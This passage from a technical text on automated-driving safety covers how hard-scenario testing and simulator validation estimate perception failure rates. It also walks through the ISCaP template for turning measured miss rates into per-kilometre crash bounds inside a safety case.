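Here θᵢ is the probability of failure within one type of scenario, rather than a belief, and Opᵢ is that type's share of normal operation. A tester can run as many rainy scenarios as necessary and weight the result by Opᵢ afterward. But if a search program picks the hardest cases within a type, their failure rate doesn't estimate θᵢ unless the tester corrects for the selection.

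Tests on difficult scenarios can be less likely to find a fault than tests on random ones. Suppose a car has one fault, which causes failure in a share q of normal scenarios, and engineers repair it if a test reveals it. After t randomly chosen normal scenarios, the expected remaining failure probability is q(1 − q)ᵗ. If each difficult scenario reveals the fault with probability d, it is q(1 − d)ᵗ. With q = 0.1% and 1,000 scenarios, random testing leaves 0.037%. Difficult scenarios leave 0.0007% if d is 0.5%, but 0.082% if d is only 0.02% because the fault causes failure less often in the selected situations than in normal ones.

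Most selected scenarios run in a simulator, so its accuracy matters too. Zhao and colleagues suggest accepting a simulator if, with a stated confidence, its estimated failure rate is within a margin ε of the rate on real roads. In their invented example, 17 of 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%) end in a near miss. For a margin of two percentage points, the confidence is 83%, below the required 95%. An improved simulator with 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios passes.

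A margin of two percentage points is 20 times the violation rate permitted for fences, so this check would be far too coarse for the worked budget. The proposed procedure also lets testers add simulated data until the simulator passes, which weakens the stated confidence in the same way as extending an invariance test after a violation. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their example doesn't suit rare failures, and that failure rates can be equal even when the failures are very different. For invariance tests, recreating real encounters in the simulator and checking whether the same pairs show violations would be more informative.

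### How measured rates enter a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe a six-stage process for building one for a machine-learning component, starting from the safety requirements of the whole system. *The missing link*, which also analyzed the approach to a stopped car, provides a template called ISCaP for connecting the two levels with numbers. It multiplies three factors:

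| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure: share of sensor frames that end an approach to a stopped car | 0.0022 | assumes one stopped car every 500 m |
| Share of approaches with at least 14 missed detections | 0.0000998 | measured miss rates, assuming independent misses |
| Share of those approaches that end in a crash | 1 | cautious judgment |
| Product | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | |

The product is a rate per frame, so it can't be compared directly with the fence example's budget of 10⁻⁷ per km, although the numbers are close. The car travels 1.11 m between frames, so the upper bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per km, or one crash every 5,000 km. This is 2,000 times the fence budget. The actual crash rate may be lower, but this bound would not support a claim of 10⁻⁷ per km.

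The measured part is also less certain than it seems. Crowded scenes make up 3.5% of the data but contribute 89% of the bound, and the estimate for them rests on three misses in 67 frames. The researchers used the normal approximation to get an upper limit of 0.110 on the miss rate in these scenes. The exact binomial method gives 0.154, which makes the final bound about 16 times higher.

An invariance result would enter the argument in the middle row. ISCaP groups approaches by conditions that affect perception but not the driving task, such as lighting or an object's color. A fence in the background is one such condition. If a fence is present in a share w of approaches and raises the share of those approaches with at least 14 misses by a, it adds w × a to the middle factor.

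Every row still depends on expert judgment. Counting all of these approaches as crashes errs on the safe side but requires a much larger test. In the fence example, the same assumption would lower the permitted violation rate to 0.001% and raise the number of test pairs to about 300,000. One stopped car every 500 m could be too many or too few, and assuming that misses are independent probably makes the bound too low.

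Someone also has to judge whether the list of hazards is complete. *The missing link* suggests using a catalog of crash types that covers 99.4% of reported crashes of light vehicles. This suggestion assumes that automated cars crash in the same ways as cars driven by people.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* applied the template in 2025 to a camera-based detector and a more varied set of street images. The middle factor was 0.23, and the product was 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame, or almost one crash every 2 km. This rate is not believable, mainly because the calculation treated each miss in a single image as a crash, whereas the original analysis required at least 14. The decision on whether the resulting safety case is acceptable is left to a human safety expert.

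According to Herd and colleagues, industry typically neither has nor requires complete statistical evidence for a whole system, and safety cases combine numbers for selected components with qualitative reasoning about the rest. A manufacturer that uses a permitted violation rate of 0.1% in a safety case should therefore state which factors behind that rate come from tests and which from judgment.
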